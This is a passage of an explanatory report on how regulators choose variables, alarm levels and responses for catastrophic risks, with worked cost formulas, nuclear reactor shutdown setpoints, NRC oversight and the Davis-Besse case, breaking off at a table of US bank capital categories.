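# Regulatory thresholds and alarm triggers for catastrophic risks: choosing the variable, the level and the response

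## The parts of a threshold rule and how to calculate an alarm level

A threshold rule has three parts: a measured variable, a level, and a response that follows when the variable passes the level. Governments and companies use such rules to manage risks that could be catastrophic. Operators shut down a nuclear reactor when an instrument reading passes a set level, and bank supervisors step in when a bank's capital falls too low. Health authorities have tied restrictions on daily life to hospital admissions, and astronomers issue warnings when the estimated probability of an asteroid impact passes a stated figure. More recently, lawmakers have attached duties to AI models trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, and AI developers have promised extra safeguards for models that show certain dangerous abilities.

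A threshold rule sets the variable, the level and the response before an emergency happens. All three choices involve compromises. The risk itself is often impossible to measure, so the variable has to be something measurable that changes with it. An early alarm leaves time to act but will often be false, and responding to it may be expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested from three experts, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends planning from the start to change the level and, if necessary, the variable.

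### The vocabulary, with a smoke alarm as the example

A household smoke alarm follows a simple threshold rule. The variable is the concentration of particles in the air, the level is the concentration at which the siren starts, and the response is that everybody leaves the house. The household cares about fire, so fire is the underlying quantity. Smoke is a proxy, a variable that people measure in place of the underlying quantity because they can do so more easily, earlier or more safely. Smoke appears early in a fire, and a cheap sensor can detect it. But *Embedded Spatial–Temporal Convolutional Neural Network Based on Scattered Light Signals* explains that common detectors react to all aerosols and cannot tell smoke from harmless particles.

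A false alarm is a response when no disaster was coming, such as a siren set off by shower steam. A fire that spreads while the siren stays silent is a miss. The two errors are connected because people who hear many false alarms become slower to react to real ones. *An Online Anomaly Detection Approach for Fault Detection on Fire Alarm Systems* points out this danger in buildings.

The limit is the level beyond which serious harm becomes likely, so it must not be passed. For the household, it is the density of smoke at which people can no longer find the door. The alarm level is set short of the limit, and the distance between them is the margin. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the moment when a response would come too late. Nuclear engineers also separate the alarm level from the limit when they place shutdown settings below a safety limit. Earth scientists do the same when they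 propose "planetary boundaries" for the climate and the ozone layer. They do not know exactly where the tipping points lie, and *Tipping points toward sustainability* describes the policy logic of drawing each boundary on the safe side of the whole zone of uncertainty.

A staged rule has several alarm levels, unlike a smoke alarm, which has one, and each level has a stronger response than the one before. For example, the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, issues severe-weather warnings in four colours, each with matching advice: green ("no severe weather"), yellow ("be aware"), amber ("be prepared") and red ("take action").

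Rules also differ in how far they bind the regulator. A mandatory response must follow once the variable passes the level, while a discretionary one lets the regulator wait. Discretion allows for unforeseen circumstances, but it can also mean that an alarm leads to no action. Vietnam's surveillance of disease events can detect an outbreak a day or two sooner than other methods, yet an official quoted in *Assessing policy readiness for climate-informed infectious disease early warning systems in Vietnam* said that "most of the time we do not act strongly on that". The country's policies set no standard warning levels linking a signal to an action. Dutch planners have gone further in preparing for sea-level rise. According to *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts*, their Delta Programme names its indicators in advance, including how often the storm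 surge barriers close and how much sand the coast needs.

A rule also needs a stand-down level, at which the response ends. Designers often set it below the alarm level, or above it if the danger is a fall in the variable, as with bank capital. Suppose the alarm level is 70 and the instrument has a typical error of 6. While the true value is 70, about half the readings will fall on either side, and a rule with only one level would switch the response on and off at random. With a stand-down level of 55, a single reading would end the response by mistake less than 1% of the time. The response may also be holding the variable down, in which case a reading of 69 is no evidence that the danger has passed. The drawback of a lower stand-down level is that the response sometimes lasts longer than necessary.

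### Calculating the level from the costs of error

The best alarm level depends on three numbers and on how well the signal separates dangerous cases from safe ones. T is the loss from acting, D is the loss from an unprevented disaster, and P is the prior probability of a disaster, before anyone looks at the signal. If we assume for now that the response always works, acting results in a loss of T whether or not a disaster was coming. Waiting results in a loss of D if a disaster comes and no loss otherwise.

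Now suppose the signal reads x. Write f₁(x) for the likelihood of that reading when a disaster is coming and f₀(x) for its likelihood when none is. By Bayes' theorem the probability of disaster, given the reading, is

p(x) = P f₁(x) / [P f₁(x) + (1 − P) f₀(x)]

Waiting costs p(x)D on average and acting costs T, so it pays to act whenever p(x) is greater than T/D. Putting the expression for p(x) into that inequality and rearranging gives the rule in terms of the signal:

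act when f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (1 − P) / [P(D/T − 1)]

The left side measures how much more likely the reading is when a disaster is coming than when it is not. The right side is how strong the evidence must be to justify the response. It falls as disasters become more probable or more costly relative to the response.

The simpler version, p > T/D, is familiar in medicine. The physician Randolph Nesse uses it in *The smoke detector principle* (2018) to explain why the body's defences overreact. In his example, fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion's attack is equivalent to a loss of 10,000, so an animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Of the noises that only just reach that level, 99% are harmless. Doctors reason in a similar way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that they treat suspected malaria at a low probability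 but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. The burden of the treatment accounts for much of the difference.

An example shows how far the alarm level can move. Suppose the prior probability of disaster is 1%, and the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in safe cases and 2 before disasters. The likelihood ratio at a reading x is then e^(2x − 2). Setting this equal to the right-hand side above and solving for x gives an alarm level of 1 plus half the natural logarithm of that right-hand side.

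| | Disaster costs 20 times the response | Disaster costs 1,000 times the response |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed to act | 5.2 | 0.10 |
| Alarm level | 1.83 | −0.16 |
| Safe cases that set off a false alarm | 3% | 56% |
| Disasters missed | 43% | 1.6% |
| Share of all alarms that are false | 86% | 98% |
| Average cost per case, with the alarm | 0.13 T | 0.72 T |
| Average cost per case, never acting | 0.2 T | 10 T |

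In the first column, the regulator tolerates missing more than two disasters in five, because catching more would mean paying for too many needless responses. In the second column, the best level is below the average reading for a safe case, so more than half of the safe cases set off the alarm and 98% of alarms are false. This is still the cheapest rule available. Without a signal, acting in every case would be cheaper than never acting, because a 1% chance of losing 1,000 T is an expected loss of ten times the cost of the response. The signal saves money by identifying cases in which it is safe to do nothing.

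A long record of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that somebody set a level badly. When the stakes are high enough, a rule that rarely gives false alarms is probably missing disasters that it ought to catch. Whether people will tolerate frequent false alarms depends mainly on the cost of the first response. The two columns of the table compare a response costing 50 with one costing 1, for a disaster costing 1,000. In a thousand cases, the expensive response produces about 34 false alarms, which cost about 1,700 in total, while the cheap one produces about 556, which cost 556. The total cost, including missed disasters, is about 6,300 for the expensive response and about 720 for the cheap one. Even if the cheap response prevented only half of the disasters it was used against, its total cost would be slightly lower than that of the expensive one, at about 5,600.

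If the response prevents only a fraction e of the loss, eD replaces D in the formula and the alarm becomes less worth having. *Signalling disease outbreaks* analysed a dengue warning system in Brazil that caught 57% of outbreaks and had a false alarm rate of 12%. With the same signal quality, the system was very cost-effective in 25 of 27 states if the response stopped 70% of outbreaks, but would benefit only 8 states if the response stopped 30%.

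A staged rule repeats the same reasoning for each stage. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, applied it to heavy rain in Devon, England. They assigned a loss to every combination of warning and weather, and chose the warning with the lowest expected loss. For a typical member of the public, they assumed that preparing causes a loss of 4 under a yellow warning, 12 under amber and 25 under red, while heavy rain without a warning causes a loss of 100. Each higher colour prevents more of the damage. If we simplify the weather to either very light or very heavy rain, their figures imply a yellow warning once the probability of heavy rain passes about 8%, amber at about 31% and red at about 59%.

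The researchers then made a second table for the forecaster, with losses that represent embarrassment. A red warning before a dry day gives the forecaster a loss of 70, compared with 25 for the public. Under the same simplification, the forecaster should issue nothing until the probability reaches about 36%. In the full calculation with the Devon data, the forecaster never issued a red warning, whereas the public would have wanted one for the three highest categories of forecast rain. The Met Office's first-guess tool behaved much like the forecaster and gave one red warning in the winter of 2013–14. The loss figures are hypothetical, chosen by the researchers to seem reasonable, but the incentive they illustrate is real. An agency that is blamed for false alarms but suffers little of the damage from misses will tend to set its levels too high for the people it serves.

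### Leaving time to act

The cost formula assumes that a response starting at the alarm will arrive in time. For a variable that climbs towards a limit, this has to be secured separately, by the margin. The variable goes on rising while the response takes effect, and the true value may already be higher than the reading. The margin has to cover both:

margin = rate of rise × response time + k × measurement error

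If the variable rises by 4 a week and the response takes five weeks to work, the variable will rise by 20 in that time. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6 and k is 1.645, the allowance for error is about 10. With a limit of 100, the alarm level is therefore 100 − 20 − 10, or about 70.

The choice of k depends on how high a chance of a missed alarm the regulator will accept. With normally distributed errors, a k of 1.645 leaves a 5% chance that the true value exceeds the reading by more than the allowance. A regulator who wanted that chance to be one in a thousand would use 3.09 and sound the alarm at about 61. The more costly the disaster is relative to the response, the larger k should be.

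Where growth is exponential, subtraction no longer works and the margin becomes a factor. If the variable doubles every d weeks and the response takes τ weeks, then

alarm level = limit × 2^(−τ/d)

before any allowance for error. With a limit of 100, weekly doubling and the same five weeks, the alarm must sound at about 3. At that point the situation looks harmless, and people who judge by the present level will find the alarm absurd. Such a rule is also very sensitive to the growth rate. If the doubling time is five days instead of seven, the alarm level drops from 3 to 0.8. Measurement error that is proportional to the variable lowers the level by a further factor, e^(−ks), where s is the standard deviation of the error on a logarithmic scale.

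Some indicators cannot provide the lead time at any setting. Radhakrishnan, Pavithran and colleagues (2025), in *Early warnings are too late when parameters change rapidly*, studied statistical signs that a system is about to flip from one state into another. When conditions changed fast, the signs appeared only after the system had passed the critical point. No lowering of the alarm level helps in that situation, and the regulator needs a different variable, a faster response or a slower approach to the limit. (The choice between a late direct measure and an early proxy turns on the same arithmetic.)

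### When it is best to wait and monitor

So far the choice has been whether to act. Many staged rules add a middle band, usually amber, in which the authority watches closely but holds back from the full response. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), the economist Kim Kaivanto argues for such a band using signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing a cut-off for a noisy signal. He considers whether a regulator should stop an innovation, permit it or wait, and starts from a general form of the formula above, in which each of the four combinations of decision and outcome may have its own cost.

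If a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm, the best alarm level is so low that almost any evidence would trigger it. Waiting for more evidence is then pointless, and the regulator should intervene now (red). If a false alarm is far more harmful than a miss, almost no evidence would trigger the alarm, and the regulator should permit the activity now (green). Between these extremes, more evidence could change the decision, so the best policy is to wait and monitor (amber).

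The width of the amber band depends mostly on the quality of the signal. Kaivanto illustrates the extremes with a numerical tolerance for treating an alarm as practically certain or practically impossible. In the worked example above, with its 1% prior probability, that tolerance gives an amber band that runs from a disaster costing 1.07 times as much as the response to one costing nearly 150,000 times as much. If the two distributions are only half a standard deviation apart, the band shrinks to between about 24 and 425 times. If the signal is worthless, the band disappears, and the regulator should act only if the disaster costs more than 100 times as much as the response. Poor evidence is therefore a reason to decide at once whether to act, although the common instinct is to wait when the science is weak. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust the science altogether treat the signal as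 worthless, so they will split into a camp that wants to ban the activity and one that wants no restrictions.

In this argument, amber is only the range in which evidence still matters, and the model assigns no loss to delay. A fuller model from medicine includes gathering evidence as a third option, alongside treating and doing nothing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* recounts how two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, showed that the availability of a test splits the single treatment threshold in two. Below the lower threshold the doctor does nothing, above the upper one the doctor treats without testing, and in between the doctor tests and follows the result. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* states the underlying principle that a test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision.

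The two thresholds follow from the costs already introduced. Suppose again that the disaster costs 20 times as much as the response, so that without a test it is worth acting above a probability of 5%. Suppose also that a free and instant test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe cases. Testing is then the best choice for any probability between about 0.6% and 32%. A fee for the test, or damage done while waiting for its result, narrows this band from both ends. For a catastrophic risk, the damage from waiting is likely to exceed the fee, and an amber band is worth having only if the margin leaves time for the test.

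### Warnings of tipping points

Climate scientists and economists have studied alarm levels for cases where nobody knows where the limit is. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly, as when a fish stock collapses or an ice sheet begins an unstoppable retreat. The usual warning sign is that the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. If y is the system's distance from equilibrium at one measurement, its distance at the next is φy plus noise, where φ = e^(−αΔ), α is the rate of recovery and Δ is the time between measurements. As the tipping point approaches, α falls towards 0 and φ rises towards 1, so a rising φ can serve as the variable in a threshold rule.

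A measured loss of resilience is an imperfect proxy for an approaching tipping point. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, argue that a system can lose resilience for other reasons, with no tipping point nearby. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list the conditions the method relies on, such as slow and steady pressure on the system and modest random noise, and note that users often cannot check them. They also insist that a warning must come with a time horizon, because nobody can score a prediction without a date. In line with the cost formula, they say that one should take an action that costs nothing without waiting for a warning, and that the more a false alarm costs, the more carefully one has to weigh that cost against the benefit of acting in time.

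Florian Diekert, Daniel Heyen and two fellow economists studied what happens when a decision-maker knows they have such a warning system (*Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, 2025). The system consists of an indicator that rises as the tipping point gets closer and a trigger value at which the decision-maker receives a warning. The manager of a fishery, for example, decides how much to catch without knowing how much the stock can bear. The indicator gives information only while the manager is putting the stock under pressure, so the manager has to take some risk to learn about the danger.

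The warning system makes the manager more careful at first. A warning confirms that caution was right, but if none comes, the manager concludes that the tipping point is probably further away and takes larger catches. Although that inference is rational, the total risk of collapse can end up higher than it would have been without a warning system. *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, a University of Augsburg summary of the work, describes a trade-off between the trigger value that gives the greatest economic gain and the one that reduces risk the most. A sensible choice lies somewhere between the two. A companion paper, *Early warning systems* (Heyen, Diekert and colleagues, 2025), finds that the best design depends on the size of the possible damage and on how averse to risk the decision-maker is.

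These results are theoretical and assume a manager whose own actions bring the tipping point closer. Behaviour may differ where the danger has other causes. Still, unlike the simple formula, they take into account that the level of an alarm also determines what people do before it goes off.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats P as known, but for rare disasters P is usually a guess. In the worked example with a disaster costing 1,000 times the response, a regulator who believed the prior probability was 0.1% instead of 1% would set the alarm level at 1.0 instead of −0.16. If the true probability was 1%, this mistake would cost about 1.03 T per case on average. The opposite mistake, assuming 1% when the true probability was 0.1%, would cost about 0.26 T. So at these stakes it is better to err towards the higher probability, though a regulator who errs by a large enough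 factor will respond to everything.

The two likelihoods f₁ and f₀ are no easier to estimate. Researchers can always find an indicator and a level that would have predicted past tipping events, but *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that the same settings may produce false alarms or misses when applied to future ones. Other fields have no past disasters to learn from, and tests provide little evidence about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test that puts 520 hostile prompts to an AI model and gets no harmful answer. This result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts compared with one that misbehaves once in 2,000. Somebody who thought the worse rate 1% likely before the test should now think it 0.77% likely. When the evidence is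 this weak, the decision to raise an alarm depends almost entirely on the prior probability and the costs.

The calculation fails if harm is unbounded. As D grows without limit, the evidence required falls to zero, and the rule says to act whatever the signal. Some people do reason this way about extinction, or about values they refuse to trade against anything else. Kaivanto argues that costs must be finite for the comparison to make sense, and concedes that interest groups will fight over the figures. He doubts that anyone can list the costs for general-purpose AI models, because their possible uses are open-ended. A regulator can still use the formula in reverse, by taking a proposed alarm level and calculating the ratio of D to T that its defenders must be assuming.

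Finally, the formula treats disaster as a matter of chance, but in most regulated fields people know the rule and respond to it. A firm may keep its reading just under the level without reducing the danger. Where the response requires many parties to act together, they may fail to do so. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment in which groups had to contribute money to avert a shared catastrophe without knowing how much would be enough. A warning that narrowed the uncertainty to within 10% of the true amount increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A warning that narrowed it only to within 30% did not have that effect.

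## Nuclear reactors: shutdown settings placed below the safety limit

Nuclear reactors offer nearly ideal conditions for a threshold rule. Instruments measure the important variables continuously, engineers know roughly how large the measurement errors are, and the response takes seconds. When a reading passes its setting, a protection system inserts neutron-absorbing rods into the core and stops the chain reaction, which engineers call a trip or a scram. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, also has to judge whether a whole plant is safe enough, using much less certain variables.

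### From the damage point to the shutdown setting

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, pumps circulate water through the core at about 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi). This pressure keeps the water liquid at high temperature. The steel vessel and pipes that hold the water are one of the barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public, and too much pressure could break them.

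Engineers show that a reactor vessel's damage point lies above a certain pressure, without bursting a vessel to find it. According to NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), the design pressure is 2,500 psi, or about 2,485 psi on a gauge that reads zero in open air. Before fuel is loaded, engineers test the components at 125% of design pressure. In operation, the pressure may exceed design pressure by no more than 10%. For the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, NRC (2014) gives a safety limit of 2,733.5 psi, which is 110% of the gauge figure.

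eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the online text of the rule that lawyers cite as 10 CFR 50.36, attaches a mandatory response to a safety limit. If any variable exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the Commission agrees. The AP1000 specifications allow an hour for this. If the reactor is already shut down when the pressure passes the limit, the operator has five minutes to bring it back, because a cooler vessel is more brittle.

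The same rule requires an alarm level, called a limiting safety system setting. Automatic protection must begin early enough to correct the problem before the variable reaches the safety limit. To choose the setting, engineers first calculate an analytical limit. They simulate the worst pressure surges the plant should survive, assume the trip begins when the true pressure reaches the analytical limit, and check that the peak stays below the safety limit. *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Reagan, Tuley and colleagues, 2000) lists an analytical limit of 2,405 psi for Beaver Valley 2 in Pennsylvania. The actual setting is 2,375 psi.

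| Gauge pressure (psi) | What it marks in a Westinghouse reactor |
|---|---|
| about 3,106 | Test before fuel loading |
| 2,733.5 | Safety limit |
| about 2,485 | Design pressure |
| 2,405 | Analytical limit (Beaver Valley 2) |
| 2,375 | Automatic shutdown setting (Beaver Valley 2) |
| 2,335 | Relief valves open |
| 2,260 | Cooling sprays start |
| 2,235 | Normal operation |

This table separates the two parts of the general margin formula, delay and measurement error. The 30 psi between the setting and the analytical limit covers instrument errors, and the gap of nearly 330 psi between the analytical limit and the safety limit gives the shutdown time to work. NRC specifications for another reactor type define the protection system's response time as the interval from when the variable passes its setting until power to the scram valves is cut off. The rods then need time to move, and the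 fuel goes on producing heat.

The lower rows form a staged rule. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes a plant with a trip setting of 2,385 psi. As pressure rises, a controller first turns down the heaters that maintain it, then opens sprays that condense some of the steam, and then the relief valves open. The reactor trips only if these less disruptive measures fail, so a trip is rarely necessary. Spring-loaded safety valves provide a last defence.

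The trip also requires high readings from at least two of four sensors. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of reading falsely high and, separately, a 1% chance of failing to register a real rise. If the failures are independent, the chance of a false trip is about 0.06%, and the chance of a miss, which requires at least three sensors to fail, is about 4 in a million. Extra sensors can therefore reduce both errors, whereas moving the alarm level reduces one and increases the other. The benefit shrinks if a common fault, such as a bad calibration procedure, affects all four sensors.

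### When the safety limit is itself a proxy

In a boiling water reactor, the danger is that a film of steam forms around a fuel rod and insulates it, so that the metal cladding overheats, reacts with the water and weakens. Operators can easily measure pressure but cannot observe this damage directly, so NRC standard specifications for General Electric reactors set the limit on a calculated ratio. The ratio is the power at which a fuel assembly would begin to lose normal boiling, divided by the power it is producing. Normal boiling starts to break down at a ratio of 1.00, and the safety limit for one common fuel is 1.07. Even 1.00 is some way from disaster, since tests indicate that this fuel can survive for an extended period after normal boiling has ended.

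A limit may also change as the fuel is used. In the AP1000, the temperature at the centre of the fuel must stay below 5,080°F when the fuel is fresh, and this limit falls by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy produced per tonne of uranium.

The operating licence makes these limits legally binding. In an example from NRC training material, a safety analysis assumes a maximum pressure of 1,325 psi, and the licence then sets that pressure as a limit. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, defines the variable more generally. According to the eCFR, it calls for operating limits on whatever could, if exceeded, stop the plant from performing a required safety function. That wording suits designs in which water pressure may not be the main concern.

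### Calculating the setting

For example, at Grand Gulf, a boiling water reactor in Mississippi, the analytical limit for pressure at the top of the vessel is 1,095 psi. Entergy's *Technical Specification Setpoint Determination for Reactor Dome Pressure Scram* (2013) lists the errors that could make the instruments read too low. The allowance for each error is about two standard deviations, so k in the general margin formula is about 2.

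| Source of error | Allowance (psi) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the pressure transmitter | 2.50 |
| Effect of temperature on the transmitter | 3.00 |
| Variation in the power supply | 0.23 |
| Accuracy of the unit that triggers the trip | 3.00 |
| Equipment used to calibrate the transmitter | 5.30 |
| Equipment used to calibrate the trip unit | 3.75 |
| Transmitter drift over 30 months | 6.05 |
| Drift caused by temperature | 5.00 |

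Independent errors are seldom all in the same direction, so engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root. This gives about 8.2 psi for the first six errors and about 7.8 psi for the two kinds of drift. Entergy, the plant's operator, then adds these two results directly, which is more cautious than combining them by squares again. The total is 16.0 psi, so the highest acceptable setting is 1,079 psi. Adding all eight figures directly would give 28.8 psi.

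The plant's actual setting is 1,064.7 psi, 14 psi lower than the calculation requires. The highest pressure in normal operation is 1,040 psi, so this extra caution reduces the room for harmless fluctuations from 39 psi to about 25.

NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021) endorses an industry standard for setpoint calculations, ANSI/ISA 67.04.01-2018. ISA, the professional society that publishes the standard, lists it as reaffirmed in 2025. The allowance for each random error must cover at least 95% of cases, and engineers must have 95% confidence that it does. The confidence requirement matters when data are scarce, because an estimate from ten instruments could easily be too small. If the data cannot support a statistical estimate, engineers must use a figure large enough to bound the error and document their reasons.

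The allowance for drift has been harder to settle. Suppose a manufacturer promises drift of no more than 0.25% of the instrument's range in six months, and the plant recalibrates every 24 months. If drift always continues in the same direction, the four six-month figures add up to an allowance of 1%. If each period is independent, the allowance is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.5%. For an instrument with a range of 1,500 psi, the two allowances are 15 and 7.5 psi. The NRC generally accepts estimates based on the plant's own calibration records, and under the standard those records also serve as a check on the original assumptions. If a test shows that a setting has moved outside a predefined band, in either direction, technicians must evaluate the instrument before returning it to service.

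### What an unnecessary shutdown costs

A 1,000-megawatt reactor idle for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth nearly $1 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. Trips also strain equipment and rely on safety systems that might fail, so an overly cautious alarm level can increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and part of the core melted. To keep such valves shut, operators of reactors of the same make, Babcock & Wilcox, raised the valves' opening pressure from 2,255 to 2,450 psi. They also lowered the pressure that triggers an automatic shutdown, or trip, from 2,355 to 2,300 psi, and added automatic trips for some faults that would have raised the pressure. The B&W Owners Group (1985), which represented the operators, found that trips from comparable causes doubled on average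 after these changes.

The group asked the NRC to restore the old trip setting. In slow disturbances, where pressure rises by 1 or 2 psi a second, the extra 55 psi would give staff half a minute to a minute to correct the fault. The group judged that the old setting could probably have prevented 12 of 47 high-pressure trips. Together with a related change to the rule for turbine failures, it would have reduced the average from 5.3 to 4.6 trips per plant per year.

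The group estimated that the higher setting would add very little danger. Pressure surges would open a relief valve about twice in 100,000 reactor-years, while other causes, mainly deliberate action by operators, would open one about eight times in 100 reactor-years. The group had a financial interest in this result, and the estimate depended on a simulation. Still, the group was right to consider how much a stricter setting reduces the total risk from all causes.

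### Why core damage frequency replaced the health goals

Settings for individual variables do not measure a plant's overall safety. In 1986, the NRC adopted safety goals that are defined relative to the other risks people face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. At the US death rates that the NRC uses, these goals equal about 0.5 prompt deaths and 2 cancer deaths per million people a year.

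Deaths this rare leave no usable record, so analysts calculate the risk. They begin with the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could damage the core. Then they estimate how often the containment building would fail and how much radioactive material would escape. Finally, they model the wind, the evacuation, the radiation doses and the resulting deaths. Each stage adds uncertainty, and the last depends on the weather and the local population, which the plant's operator does not control.

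For most decisions, the NRC therefore uses two surrogate measures from earlier in an accident. Core damage frequency should be below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Large early release frequency, which counts major releases before people nearby have had time to leave, should be below about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A 2007 NRC staff study used pessimistic assumptions to connect these figures to the health goals. If a large early release gives a person nearby a 3% chance of prompt death, one such release in 100,000 years means a yearly risk of 3 in 10 million, below the goal of 5 in 10 million. If core damage gives people within ten miles a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer, a yearly frequency of 1 in 10,000 means a yearly risk of 0.4 in a million, below the goal of 2 in a million.

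The surrogates are easier to calculate, and they focus attention on equipment and procedures that the operator can improve. Unlike a pressure reading, though, they are outputs of a model, which requires failure rates for pumps, valves and people. The need for such rates is one source of doubt about using similar figures for AI. The surrogates also omit some things the public cares about, such as contaminated land. A frequency that seems low for one reactor is less reassuring for a fleet. If all of the roughly 95 US reactors were exactly at the target, the country could expect core damage about once a century.

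### The Reactor Oversight Process

Since 2000, the NRC has graded the faults its inspectors find by how much they add to a plant's core damage frequency. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, a fault is green if it adds less than 1 in a million per year. White covers increases from there to 1 in 100,000, yellow those up to 1 in 10,000, and red anything higher. A red fault by itself therefore adds at least as much risk as the target allows for the whole plant. Faults that affect large early releases have thresholds ten times stricter, and areas such as security have separate criteria.

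Plants also report performance indicators, which are graded with the same colours. One is the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year of running. The indicator turns white above 3 scrams, yellow above 6 and red above 25. The Babcock & Wilcox average in the early 1980s would probably have been white. The count includes shutdowns that staff start by hand, which gives them a small reason to hesitate when they should shut the reactor down.

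The action matrix combines findings and indicators to decide the response:

| Results for the plant | NRC response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections |
| One or two white | Extra inspection of the causes and the repairs |
| Three white in the same area, or one yellow | Broader inspection and meetings with senior officials |
| Repeated or multiple failures in different areas, several yellow, or one red | Extensive inspection of the whole plant, with formal commitments or orders possible |
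| Unacceptable overall performance | Shutdown, with orders to change, suspend or revoke the licence |

The matrix replaced a system that critics had considered too subjective, and it lets an operator predict what a bad result will lead to. No number of colours leads automatically to the last row, which applies only if the Commission decides that it no longer has confidence in the operator. The NRC has a mandatory response when pressure passes a safety limit, but it keeps its discretion over the most expensive response to poor management.

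### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, soon after the new process began, workers at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio, found a large cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick was left to hold back coolant at more than 2,000 psi.

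The pressure had been normal. Safety limits and trip settings are set for a vessel at full strength, and the corrosion had weakened the vessel without changing the pressure reading. The plant measured leakage, but the leak was well below the limit of one gallon a minute. There were other signs that someone could have put together. Acid deposits had built up on the head, and rust was clogging the filters of air monitors so fast that staff had to replace them every day or two. The NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer.

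After other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators in August 2001 to inspect the most vulnerable reactors by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the decision, and that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would act.

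That burden of proof contradicts the cost formula, under which a small probability justifies a shutdown if the possible disaster is bad enough. A later NRC analysis estimated that the plant's condition had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over the year before the shutdown, 60 times the threshold for a red finding. The red finding reflected the severity of the failure well, but the NRC issued it in 2003, more than a year after workers had discovered the cavity and far too late for it to serve as an alarm.

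The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost its owner about $600 million. The NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor heads, and in 2006 it revised its oversight process to focus more on safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety first and act on warning signs.

### Is nearly everything green?

Critics say the process hardly distinguishes one plant from another. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed more than 4,000 inspection findings from the first five years. It found that 97% were green and that fewer than 1% of indicator reports had passed the level for concern.

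The NRC replies that operators must correct green faults too, and that the colours determine only how much extra attention a plant needs. It also attributes the results partly to improvement in the industry. When it designed the process, it set many of the green–white levels so that about 95% of plants would have met them in the mid-1990s. As the industry improved, almost every plant came to meet them. Tightening the levels would distinguish between plants again, but it would rank them against each other rather than test whether each one is acceptably safe.

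The share of green results cannot settle this argument, because serious faults should be rare in a well-run industry. A better test is whether the process flagged plants before their worst problems came to light, which it failed to do at Davis-Besse. That case shows that a plant can look good on every measured variable while an unmeasured one deteriorates, though one case cannot establish how often the process misses such problems. The same audit found that more than three-quarters of plants had received extra oversight at some time, so the levels were strict enough to trigger some response.

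Recent policy has focused on the cost of oversight. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to look for ways to make inspections more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to revise its regulations, including the oversight process, to reduce "unnecessary burdens" while responding to credible risks, with final rules due by November 2026. The cost formula supports removing checks that almost never change a decision, but a long run of green results is weak evidence that an inspection is such a check. At Davis-Besse, no indicator measured the state of the vessel head, so someone had to inspect it to find the damage.

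## Banks: capital ratios that oblige supervisors to act

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes to depositors and other lenders. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with assets of $100 million and capital of $8 million can lose up to $8 million and still repay everyone in full.

When a US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors up to $250,000 each from a fund that banks pay into. The FDIC therefore wants supervisors to close a failing bank while its assets still cover its deposits. Since 1991, a system called prompt corrective action has obliged supervisors to respond as a bank's capital falls. Once that capital is nearly gone, they have much less freedom than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which may decide for itself whether a badly run reactor should close.

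### The five categories

Section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code creates five capital categories and lets supervisors set most of the ratios that define them. eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions* gives the current ratios for banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, and eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories* gives the same ratios for national banks.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio | Main response |
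|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
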